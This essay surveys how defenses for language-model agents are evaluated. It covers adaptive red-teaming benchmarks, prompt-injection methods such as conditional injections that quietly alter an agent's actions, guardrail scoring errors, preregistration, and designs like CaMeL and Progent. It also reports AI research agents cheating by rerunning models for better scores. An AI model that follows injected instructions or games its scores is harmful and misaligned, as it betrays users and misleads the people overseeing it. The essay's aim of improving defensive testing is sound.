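*Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, describes a benchmark for language-model agents, presented at the 2026 ICML conference, in which one model attacks another. In its 21 scenarios, the attacker receives the defender's response and can change its approach in the next round. The defender has no memory of earlier rounds. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time when only the attacker's first turn counted, and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time over 15 rounds.

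Some of that increase may come from repetition. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who learned nothing would still succeed at least once in 15 attempts 14% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁵). Comparing the adaptive attacker with one that made 15 unrelated attempts would separate the effect of adaptation from that of repetition. Either way, a test that stopped after the first turn would have made these defenders look almost perfect.

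Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. Overall success rates were similar against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Claude and 7% of the time against GPT-5.4. Each defender faced only 15 attacks per scenario, so the true rate behind the 60% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 80%.

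Authors can now test their own defenses with ready-made adaptive attacks. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defense for AI agents, used three open-source attack programs and adapted each one separately to every defense it compared. Using ready-made attacks gives authors less freedom to choose a weak one, but they still run the test and decide how long it lasts.

### Cost and stopping points

The main practical objection is that adaptive tests of language models take considerable human effort, as Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They also point out that some sanity checks used for image classifiers don't work for language models. An attacker who may change an image without limit can always fool a classifier by replacing the picture, so if the attack fails, the tester knows it is flawed.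 But an attacker who may type anything to a chatbot can still fail, and the tester can't tell whether the chatbot is robust or the attack is poor.

Success is also harder to define, partly because developers set different rules. A benchmark that counts reproducing copyrighted text as a failure may penalize a model whose developer never tried to prevent it.

Schwinn and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that automated attacks were weak even against undefended models, but this was soon out of date. Later that year, the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded every time against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro. The proposals from Schwinn and colleagues are still sensible. They want researchers to test one kind of harm at a time, use models that anyone can download, and compare results on shared leaderboards.

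Even static tests can take a lot of compute. FAR.AI had 1,500 jailbreaks, 360 harmful requests and four models in its main comparison. Testing every combination would have taken 2.16 million runs, so the team first screened the jailbreaks on small samples. An adaptive attack would have needed a separate search for each model, with many attempts per request.

Researchers also haven't agreed on when an adaptive test is finished. *APEX* allowed one of its attack programs up to four rounds. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) allowed up to 10, and Jain and colleagues allowed 15. *RATION* (2026), which proposes an access-control system for AI agents, allowed up to 200 runs of the agent per task. These limits aren't directly comparable, because the amount of work in a round can vary.

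The limit on attempts affects how strongly a clean result supports a defense. If 10 independent attempts all fail, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If 200 fail, that upper bound drops to about 1.5%. Adaptive attempts aren't independent, and a better attacker might succeed at once, so these figures apply only to repeated tries of similar quality.

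Testers can at least check whether more effort still makes an attack more successful. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the defense that used separate detectors, they doubled the number of steps and restarted the attack ten times, but accuracy fell by only one more point. The defense was also simple, which made a hidden weakness less likely, so they stopped. Papers on language-model defenses could include a similar check by plotting the attack's success rate after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts. If the curve is still rising at the end, readers will know that the test stopped too soon.

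An adaptive-attack requirement also has to cover the defenses used for comparison. *RATION* attacked its own system adaptively but tested the other defenses only with existing attacks, and it acknowledges that this may understate their weaknesses. An honest author's defense can therefore look worse than competing defenses that faced an easier test. *APEX* avoided this by adapting the attacks to every defense.

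### Mistakes in the scoring

A stronger attack won't fix a test that gives a defense information it wouldn't have in use. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in tests of guardrails, filters that screen requests before a model sees them. The guardrail can block a harmful request, or the model can refuse it. Published results usually combine the two and credit the total to the guardrail.

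The researchers counted them separately. This was easy because the guardrail always returned the same message when it blocked a request, and the model never saw that request. They then calculated:

Guardrail's share = requests the guardrail blocked ÷ (requests the guardrail blocked + requests the model refused)

They tested a text-only guardrail called WildGuard with two models that anyone can download, using 100 requests in each setting.

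| What the guardrail could read | Blocked by the guardrail | Refused by the model | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder text, with the request in an image | 0 | All the refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, without the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last setting can't occur in a real product, because a guardrail that could read the original request would already have detected the attack. Some evaluations give the guardrail the original request anyway, and doing so cut the attack success rate from 25–48% to 1%.

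An adaptive attacker could discover that the guardrail can't read images. But improving the disguise would never expose the mistake in the last setting, because the guardrail always receives the undisguised request in that test.

The same mistake inflated the results of ECSO, a defense that converts an image into a caption and checks the answer again. ECSO appeared to lower the attack success rate by as much as 63 percentage points. When it had access only to what an attacker would send, the drop was 3 points, which could be due to chance.

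Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to published code. The original program for ECSO stores each prompt in a single field, so it can't distinguish the attacker's message from the request behind it. They found the same limitation in four other testing programs and in the benchmark itself. Even careful researchers who reuse such code can repeat the mistake without noticing. Releasing code, as the 2019 guidelines recommend, helps outsiders find errors but also helps those errors spread.

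The guardrail's share of blocked requests doesn't measure how much harm it prevents, because the model might have refused those requests anyway. A buyer needs to compare results with and without the guardrail. Harmful requests placed in images succeeded 60% of the time against one unprotected model. With either of two text-only guardrails, the rate was about the same (59% and 61%). A guardrail that could read images cut it to 2%.

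### Who asks for adaptive tests?

Adaptive testing is largely a custom among researchers. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues called it the "de facto standard" for image-classifier defenses. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes testing against AutoAttack as an "unwritten rule". That rule is weaker than the 2019 guidelines, because AutoAttack isn't designed around any particular defense.

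Testing defenses against adaptive attacks is less customary in newer areas. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, from November 2026, describes adaptive testing of defenses for web-browsing agents as limited in scope. One earlier defense was tested against adaptive attacks only in text, another was tested against a single fixed instruction aimed at its guardrail, and the developers of a third hadn't considered attacks tailored to it.

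Guidance for companies leaves them much choice in how they test safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, sets out five principles in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. In related guidance, it recommends that developers document how well their safeguards work, and lists expert attacks, static tests and automated tests as possible evidence. A developer could follow that advice without running an adaptive test. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organization GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective.

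FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published in July 2026, is more specific but doesn't require adaptive testing. Under the standard, no known or easily discovered jailbreak from a defined set of techniques should reliably get a model to help with weapons of mass destruction, explosives or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because of their cost and plan to consider them for later versions.

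The standard is useful as a minimum, since developers can meet it with defenses other companies already use. But Timm and colleagues acknowledge that a model can meet it and still be insecure.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. A government could then use the static test to rule out weak models and pay for the more expensive adaptive test only for the rest. In FAR.AI's July comparison, two models would have needed the adaptive test instead of four.

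## Would preregistration bring more failures to light?

A team can follow the guidelines for attacking its own defense, break it, and never report the result. Medicine and psychology adopted preregistration and registered reports to deal with selective reporting. Both address the problem by committing researchers to a plan before they know the results.

### How the two formats work

To preregister a study, researchers write down their hypothesis, experiment, measure of success and analysis, and post this plan in a dated registry before they run the experiment. Readers of the final paper can then compare it with the plan.

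Comparing a paper with its preregistration shows whether the success criterion changed. Suppose a trial of a useless drug measures ten outcomes, each with an independent 5% chance of appearing to improve by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the results can therefore report a success about 40% of the time, compared with 5% for those who name one outcome in advance.

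Preregistration alone doesn't oblige anyone to publish. A team that dislikes its result can drop the paper, although a public registry entry at least lets others ask what happened to the study. A registered report goes further:

1. The researchers submit a paper containing the question and the method, but no results.
2. Reviewers judge whether the question matters and whether the method can answer it, and they may ask for changes.
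3. The journal accepts the paper in principle.
4. The researchers run the study.
5. Reviewers check that the researchers followed the plan, and the journal publishes the result, whatever it is.

The journal can't reject the paper for a disappointing result, so the authors lose their main reason for hiding one, though they can still withdraw the paper or never finish the study. For AI defenses, the format would remove the penalty Carlini described for authors who break their own defenses.

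### Evidence from medicine and psychology

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart and circulatory disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had registered in advance, and 17 of them (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. All 25 trials published from 2000 onward had registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, before publication, and two of them (8%) found a significant benefit.

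Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. If the two successful trials weren't among those 12, investigators who were free to choose the outcome afterwards could have reported a success in 14 of the 25 trials, or 56%, which is almost exactly the rate before 2000.

This suggests that registration caused the drop but doesn't prove it. Every later trial registered and no earlier one did, so, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge, the effect of registration can't be separated from the effects of other changes around 2000. They could rule out tougher comparisons, since about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. But routine heart care was improving, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Some trials also registered late. Kaplan and Irvin counted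 a trial as registered if it registered before publication, and 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 2000.

The later trials also had harder targets. Ten of the 17 earlier successes were on measures such as weight, blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, but only four of the later trials had a main outcome of that kind. This doesn't account for the whole drop, because among trials whose main outcome was death or an event such as a stroke, successes still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

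Kaplan and Irvin chose large trials because researchers nearly always publish them. Their comparison therefore provides evidence about changing the success criterion, but little about unpublished studies.

The best-known evidence on registered reports comes from psychology. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the 71 registered reports published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

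Missing papers alone probably can't explain a gap that large. Suppose that 44 of every 100 hypotheses behind the ordinary papers also got positive results. For 96% of published results to be positive, journals would have to publish all 44 positive results and only about two of the 56 negative ones. In the social science study by Franco and colleagues, researchers had written up about a third of their null results. At that rate, about 70% of published results would be positive. Something else would have to explain the rest of the gap, such as researchers adjusting their hypotheses or analyses until they got a positive result.

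The difference could also come from the hypotheses. Researchers weren't randomly assigned to a format, and some may choose a registered report for an idea they doubt, such as an earlier finding they suspect is wrong. Such ideas would fail more often in any format. Scheel and colleagues therefore call reduced publication bias and fewer false positives a plausible factor in the difference. A journal could test whether the format itself matters by taking proposals from authors willing to use either one and assigning the format at random.

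Both gaps are around 50 percentage points, so committing in advance probably contributed something. How much it would help with AI defenses is much harder to guess, because machine learning researchers have barely tried it.

### Two workshops and seven missing papers

After a small trial in computer vision in 2019, researchers brought preregistration to NeurIPS. *The pre-registration experiment* (Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues, 2020) described a workshop that would review papers containing an experimental plan but no results.

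The organizers repeated the workshop in 2021. Authors submitted proposals of up to five pages in September. Those accepted presented their plans in December and had until the following spring to submit results. According to the workshop's website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, negative results were welcome, and the second review would check that authors had made a good-faith attempt to carry out the experiments.

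The 2021 workshop accepted ten proposals, but its proceedings contain only three results papers, according to dblp's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* (2021). The first workshop's proceedings, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020), contain 23 results papers, including one on adversarial robustness, though at least one of the proposals presented as a talk that year is missing.

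Results from the other seven proposals from 2021 may have appeared elsewhere. But the organizers had offered to publish negative results, so fear of rejection doesn't readily explain why those papers are missing. Some authors may have changed jobs, lost interest, or decided that a workshop paper wasn't worth months of experiments. An offer to publish evidently isn't enough when authors can drop out without penalty. Still, because the proposals are public, anyone can see that seven papers are missing and write to the authors, which isn't possible when a team quietly abandons a defense.

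Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, concluded that preregistration had not caught on in machine learning. They attributed this partly to the field's fast pace and to researchers' need to change plans as they go. They propose a two-phase review instead. Authors first submit a short version that describes the idea and experimental setup but omits the results, and reviewers make an initial decision on that. The authors then add the results for a second check.

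Reviewing papers without their results in the first round is easier to fit into a conference schedule than preregistration, because authors can finish their experiments before submitting. It prevents reviewers from rejecting a paper in that round for a negative result, but it protects less against selective reporting, since authors who already know their results can still pick the most flattering measure or submit nothing.

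### Venues for negative results

Karl and colleagues describe two kinds of negative results, those showing that a new method is no better than existing ones and those showing that an existing method is worse than people thought. They believe researchers publish the second kind more often because the community respects it more. In AI security, too, outsiders seem to publish their breaks of defenses more often than teams publish their own failures.

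A few venues accept both kinds. NeurIPS has hosted a workshop called I Can't Believe It's Not Better!, and language researchers have the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP. But when Karl and colleagues wrote, an online journal for negative results in language processing and machine learning had seen little recent activity, and a 2011 special issue on unexpected results had no successor.

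One objection to such venues is that a method may have failed only because its authors tuned it badly or made a programming error. Karl and colleagues reply that positive results can also depend on lucky settings or hand-picked data, and that reviewers should demand careful experiments in either case. Their reply is stronger for defenses than for most methods, because if an attack gets past a filter within the stated threat model, that version of the filter has failed, whatever the reason. A better version might have stopped the attack, so the team should report how hard it tried to build one.

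These venues are better for teaching researchers than for measuring how often defenses fail. Karl and colleagues want reviewers to favor surprising failures with good explanations, and see little point in publishing predictable ones. That is a reasonable way to choose what people should read, but a failure rate has to include the predictable failures too. Measuring it calls for a registry with short entries more than another set of papers.

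### Proposals from AI safety

Aaron Scher's *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* suggests that researchers register their protocols in a database linked to a journal that would guarantee publication whatever the result. Others could then see what had already been tried.

Scher ends up doubting his own proposal. A failed project reveals almost nothing if the people running it weren't competent, so someone has to review the entries, and the people best able to do that may have more useful work to do. Some safety research would stay private anyway. If researchers left out dangerous work, newcomers might infer from the gaps where to look. Scher thinks it might take fewer resources to have respected researchers speak up for negative results, or to give small grants for writing them up.

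The worry about dangerous gaps matters less for defenses, because an entry can describe the defense and the outcome of a test without including the attacks. The burden of reviewing entries is a better objection, but a small registry that accepts only defenses outsiders have agreed to attack would limit that burden.

A new peer-reviewed journal for AI alignment is unlikely to become an outlet for failed defenses soon, because it is starting with theoretical and conceptual work. When a reader asked whether it would accept papers based on their experimental setup, a member of the team called this a low priority, because the work the journal plans to publish is less exposed to publication bias than, say, experimental psychology. The journal also doesn't plan to take replications of experiments at first. These choices suit its subject, and its editorial board may change them.

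### Registering a test when nobody knows the attacks

A team can preregister the rules of the test and leave the attackers free to do what they like within them. Nobody can write an adaptive attack down in advance, and a plan that listed the attacks would make the test static.

Take the tutoring chatbot that should give pupils hints but never full solutions. A team has built a filter to enforce this and claims that attackers will succeed on fewer than 20% of homework problems. Before any attacker sees the filter, the team could register this plan:

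| What the team fixes | Example |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Attackers know how the filter works, may type anything and see every reply, but can't alter the system |
| Attackers | Three paid outsiders, helped by an automated search program |
| Attacker budget | 100 problems, with up to 200 tries at each |
| Success measure | A problem counts as a success for the attackers if any reply contains a full solution, in the judgment of two teachers |
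| Comparison | The same attackers get 100 similar problems with the filter off |
| Stopping rule | Work on a problem ends at the first success or after 200 tries, and the team can't end the test early |
| Failure threshold | 28 or more successes refute the claim, 13 or fewer support it, and anything between leaves it open |
| Publication | The team posts the result within 60 days, whatever it is |

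The thresholds allow for luck. If the attackers' true success rate were exactly 20% and their results on different problems were independent, they would succeed on 13 or fewer of the 100 problems about 5% of the time and on 28 or more about 3% of the time.

Suppose they succeed on 31 problems, after an average of 40 tries each. That is 1,240 tries at those problems, plus 13,800 at the other 69, and 99.8% of the total failed. Without a plan, the team could put "blocks 99.8% of attacks" in its abstract. With the plan, readers can see that the team had promised a different result and that the filter did not achieve it.

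A preregistered plan doesn't ensure that the attackers are skilled. The team could check their skill by having them first attack an older filter with a known weakness. If they can't break that one, their failure to break the new one should be treated as weak evidence that it works. A filter that passes the test may still be broken later, and the team can't use the plan as an excuse to ignore that.

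Cheating on preregistration is also easier in AI than in medicine. A drug trial takes years and involves hospitals and patients, so it is hard to run one secretly before registering it. But a team can test a filter in an afternoon, see that it passes, and register the test the next morning as if it hadn't been run. Using outside attackers who get access only after registration largely prevents this, because the team can't know beforehand what the attackers will find.

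Even then, the registry would miss every defense that failed in a team's private tests before the team registered anything. It would catch the defenses that looked good enough to show to outsiders and then failed. These would be fewer, but they are the failures other people most need to know about, since another team would probably have found the same idea promising.

People who break defenses could preregister too. Before a re-test, they could post a list of the defenses they intend to attack and how long they will spend on each. Readers would then also know which defenses held. Tramèr and colleagues say they reported on every defense they initially selected, and a dated list would let anyone check such a claim. Companies could do the same for bounties by announcing each one when it opens and reporting at the end whether anyone won. Neither step requires a journal or a new review process,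 so both could start well before conferences agree on registered reports for defenses.

### When AI agents run the experiments

AI agents can write up every experiment with almost no effort, and they run far more experiments than people do. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a system in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce unwanted behavior in smaller models. The ten behaviors include giving in to jailbreaks and obeying prompt injections. Across all runs, the agents proposed 1,601 methods.

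The system has something close to preregistration built in. Before training a model, an agent writes a "mini-paper" that sets out the method, the reasons for it and the data, with no results. A monitor checks that the code matches the description. The system then freezes the text and attaches it to the result, so the agent can't invent a new rationale afterwards. The researchers also fixed the benchmarks and scoring in advance, so the agents don't choose the success measure.

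Every scored attempt goes, with a copy of its code, onto a forum and a leaderboard that the other agents in the run can read. In one experiment on flattery, removing the forum cut the final score from 23.3% to 17.1% of the possible improvement. This drop is consistent with agents learning from each other's successes and failures, but Chen and colleagues ran each condition in that experiment only once, and repeated runs of the same condition differed by more than 6.2 percentage points.

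Freezing the description doesn't stop an agent from rerunning the same model in the hope of a better score. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, and 26 of those involved such reruns. Even without cheating, the top score out of many is likely to be too high. If 150 equally good methods each got a score with a random error of about 3 points (one standard deviation), the best score would on average be about 8 points above the method's true value. Readers therefore need to know the number of attempts as well as the winning method. Chen and colleagues report that number and acknowledge the bias. They also tested the chosen methods in a separate audit that wasn't used to choose them, and most still did better than the untrained models.

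For jailbreaks, the agents worked against fixed benchmarks, so a good score wouldn't show that a method can withstand an adaptive attacker. Testing that would still require the contest rules from the tutoring example.

Outsiders can learn a good deal about the failures in this study. It plots the scores of the methods the agents tried, including those rejected for damaging the model's other abilities, and breaks down the proposals by type. It also links to public code and benchmarks. But it includes only a few mini-papers and doesn't state whether outsiders can read the rest. A researcher elsewhere might therefore have to repeat failed attempts that agents in the same run could learn from.

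*Dead Science Walking*, the 2026 paper on publication bias and AI scientists, explains why that could become a bigger problem. It defines a "null result gap":

Gap = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share that hold up

For psychology, the paper takes 92% as the share of results presented as successful and 36% as the share that hold up when repeated, a gap of 56 percentage points. An AI system that learns from this literature will greatly overestimate how often ideas work. The paper argues that searching for sources, summarizing them and grading the resulting ideas could each favor positive findings further, and it multiplies assumed factors of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2 to get 2.18. Those factors are rough guesses from neighboring research, and nobody has measured them in a working system, so the result only illustrates how small biases could compound.

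Chen and colleagues' agents begin each run by reviewing published methods, then tend to settle on whatever approach dominates the literature. For flattery, 98% of the proposed methods followed the same basic recipe. But these agents test their ideas, so a bad one from the literature wastes about half an hour of training. The danger is greater for a system that writes proposals or reviews without running experiments, because it would have no way to find out that a popular idea had already failed.

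*Dead Science Walking* proposes a machine-readable database of null results. Each entry would give the hypothesis, the procedure, the outcome, the size and uncertainty of the effect, and a link to any preregistration. A frozen mini-paper with its score attached already contains most of this. For defenses, an entry would also need the threat model, the attacker's budget and the number of times the agent ran the method. Because these mini-papers describe how to train a model rather than attack one, publishing the failed ones would carry little of the risk that leads companies to keep jailbreaks secret.

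## Do published failures change safety practice?

Negative results have preceded several changes in safety practice, but the evidence that they caused the changes varies a lot. In 2025 Google DeepMind cut back its research on a tool for interpreting models after the tool did badly in tests. Companies that build AI agents relied for years on filters and warnings to stop prompt injection, and have now begun to limit what an agent can do. Some researchers who want to keep dangerous knowledge out of models now filter the training data, because attempts to delete the knowledge afterwards kept failing.

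### Sparse autoencoders

When a language model reads a prompt, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few entries, called latents, from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each latent matches a recognizable concept, such as violence or profanity.

Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the latents against, so Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on a practical task they could score. In March 2025 they reported how well SAEs detected harmful intent in prompts compared with a linear probe, a much simpler tool. A linear probe multiplies each number in the model's internal activations by a weight learned from labeled examples, adds up the results, and treats a high total as a sign of harm.

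The team trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's downloadable models. They then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some of these contained jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Others only looked harmful, such as one asking the model to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

The score was the chance that a detector would rate a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A detector that used a single latent couldn't fit its training examples well. Detectors that used about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had expected the opposite, because a detector limited to a few concepts should be less likely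 to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

A follow-up experiment explains part of the gap. An SAE can turn its latents back into an approximation of the model's original numbers. When the team trained a linear probe on that approximation instead of the original numbers, its score fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones. The SAEs had evidently lost some of the information the probe needed.

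SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless examples included questions. The team fixed this before the final comparison. Without the fix, the linear probe might also have relied on question marks, so the published comparison probably understates how useful SAEs were. Smith and colleagues think they could have found the flaw by simpler means, given more time.

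The team decided to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority than other work, such as comparing models with one another and studying models built to be deceptive. The link between result and decision is unusually clear because the same people announced both. Other people's published failures also contributed to the decision. The team called its own results "not enough to pivot on their own" and cited outside papers in which SAEs had done poorly at detection, at removing knowledge and at steering a model's behavior.

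Those papers weren't all independent of DeepMind. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found that SAEs rarely beat simpler detectors, but two of the five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the DeepMind report. In the paper's February version, Kantamneni and Engels remarked that few negative results about SAEs had been published. DeepMind published its own results in an informal post because the team didn't think they would make a good paper.

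One test can't show that a tool is useless, and Smith and colleagues raised the main objections themselves. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly at this job. Or the SAEs may have been poorly trained, which better methods could fix. Researchers at Anthropic found that SAEs were slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse, while Apollo Research, a safety organization, found linear probes better at detecting deception.

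DeepMind didn't abandon SAEs. The team expected them to remain useful for exploring unanticipated failures, and in December 2025 the company released Gemma Scope 2, a large new collection of SAEs and related tools for its Gemma 3 models. The negative result lowered expectations for SAEs and led some researchers to move to other work, which is about as large a change as a single comparison could justify.

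### From filters to limits on agents

Most early defenses against prompt injection tried to filter out hidden instructions, or warned or trained the model to ignore them. Nasr and colleagues got past twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections in October 2025, but some researchers had already turned to other approaches by then.

Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich had introduced CaMeL that spring. Willison wrote that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection in two and a half years, and that CaMeL finally broke that trend. CaMeL is designed to prevent harmful actions even if an attacker fools the model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it as a version of the "dual LLM" pattern, which divides the work between two language models.

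Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a signed lease to the landlord, whose address is in a recent email. One model receives only this request and writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the address and sends the lease. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the email and returns the address. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of information came from.

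As with other plan-then-execute defenses, text hidden in the email can't add a step to the program, but it could still trick the second model into returning the attacker's address. So before sending the lease, the software checks whether its rules allow sending it to an address from that source. If they don't, the software can block the action or ask the user.

CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, while an undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL also processed nearly three times as much text as the undefended agent. The designers showed that information could still leak by indirect routes, and they didn't try to prevent injections that only make a summary misleading.

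CaMeL came out about seven months before the October re-test, so the re-test can't have prompted it. But five of CaMeL's ten authors also worked on the re-test, including Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who had been breaking defenses together since at least 2020. Their experience with broken defenses may have influenced CaMeL's design, though the timing alone can't show that.

Companies and a government agency soon published similar advice. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

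- It processes material from untrusted sources.
- It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If an email assistant reads messages from untrusted senders, has access to private data and can send email without approval, a malicious message could make it send private messages to the attacker. Its developer could let it read only messages from trusted senders, cut off its access to private data, or require a person to approve what it sends. Meta warns that people may approve a request without reading it.

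Meta published the rule the same month as the re-test but doesn't cite the re-test, so only the timing connects them. Meta credits a similar rule for the Chromium browser and Willison's warnings about combining these abilities. It still recommends its own filter, Prompt Guard, as extra protection, although Nasr and colleagues had beaten that filter more than 90% of the time.

The connection is stronger at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by its technical director for platforms research, David C, links to both the re-test and CaMeL. SQL injection is an old attack in which someone enters database commands where a website expects ordinary data. Developers learned to prevent it by sending commands and data separately, but a language model doesn't separate the two, so prompt injection may never be completely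 fixed. David C advises developers to focus on ordinary software that limits what an agent can do, and to be wary of any product that is claimed to "stop" prompt injection.

OpenAI reached a similar position, apparently from its own experience. In December 2025, Fortune quoted the company as writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that the most effective real attacks now resemble the tricks swindlers use on people, and that filters usually miss them because recognizing one is as hard as recognizing a lie. One attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked half the time in testing.

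OpenAI still trains its models to refuse such instructions and reports that this stops most of the attacks it knows about. If the model is fooled anyway, a system called Safe Url checks whether information from the conversation is about to go to a third party. If so, it blocks the transfer or asks the user to approve it. OpenAI's 2026 business guide, *Agent security in the enterprise*, calls instructions alone "a weak defense". In its example, a coding agent may propose a change to a program but is not authorized to deploy it, whatever the agent reads.

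Attackers can try repeatedly, which is another reason to limit an agent's powers. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. An attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

### How the newer designs have fared

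In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues published preliminary results for Progent, which checks each of an agent's actions against a list of permitted ones. A language model writes the list and updates it as the agent works. The team ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on part of AgentDojo and repeated the whole experiment three times. They also designed an adaptive attack to trick the model that maintains the list into permitting a harmful action. All figures in this table are percentages.

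| Simulated setting | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, Progent | Adaptive attack success, Progent | Tasks completed, no defense | Tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Workplace chat | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 | 47.5 | 20.8 |
| Email and calendar | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 56.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 45.2 | 27.1 |

The email and calendar results can't show whether Progent improves security, because the attacks failed there without it. Across the other results, Progent cut the average attack success rate from about 39% to 6%. The adaptive attack did worse overall than the ordinary one, which suggests it was weak. Narisetty and colleagues think disguising the harmful action may have made the agent itself less likely to carry it out. They describe the result as one small data point, and they work for a company that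 builds security tools on the same principle.

With Progent's protection, the agent completed far fewer tasks in two of the three settings, and each task took about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

CaMeL's 77% also depends on the kind of task. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan in response to what it reads. They built 60 tasks that all require such changes and include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. CaMeL and Progent completed far fewer of these tasks than an undefended agent. Li and colleagues conclude that almost all of the ten defenses they tested are either insecure or too restrictive for real use. That conclusion may be too harsh for an agent that does mostly routine work, since its tasks would fall somewhere between the two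 benchmarks.

In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) varied the attacks instead. They started with 40 AgentDojo cases in which injections never succeeded, even against an undefended GPT-5.6 Luna. They then rewrote each injection so that it applied only under a stated condition, stayed close to the user's topic, and changed the content of an action without changing which tools the agent used. For example, an injection might tell the agent to change a meeting time only if the user asks about meetings.

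The new injections succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defense and 2.5% with CaMeL, the lowest rate in the test. They succeeded 7.5% of the time with PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions. The test had only 40 cases, so one attack succeeded against CaMeL and three against PromptArmor, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The agent completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor but only 27.5% with CaMeL. A buyer could reasonably prefer PromptArmor based on these results, but nobody in this experiment adapted the attacks to either defense.

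The least favorable results come from *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which studied agents that work by typing commands into a computer. It adapted Progent and the main principle of CaMeL to these agents, and neither measurably reduced attack success on any of five models. With Progent, the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1%. A warning in the prompt, repeated after each step, did much better. In a separate comparison, it cut average attack success from 58.2% to 14.3%.

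These results don't show that warnings are the better defense. Nguyen and colleagues used attacks written without the defenses in mind, and warnings had also looked good against fixed attacks before Nasr and colleagues defeated them. Nguyen and colleagues also limit their conclusion to their own adaptations of the defenses, which left out much of CaMeL.

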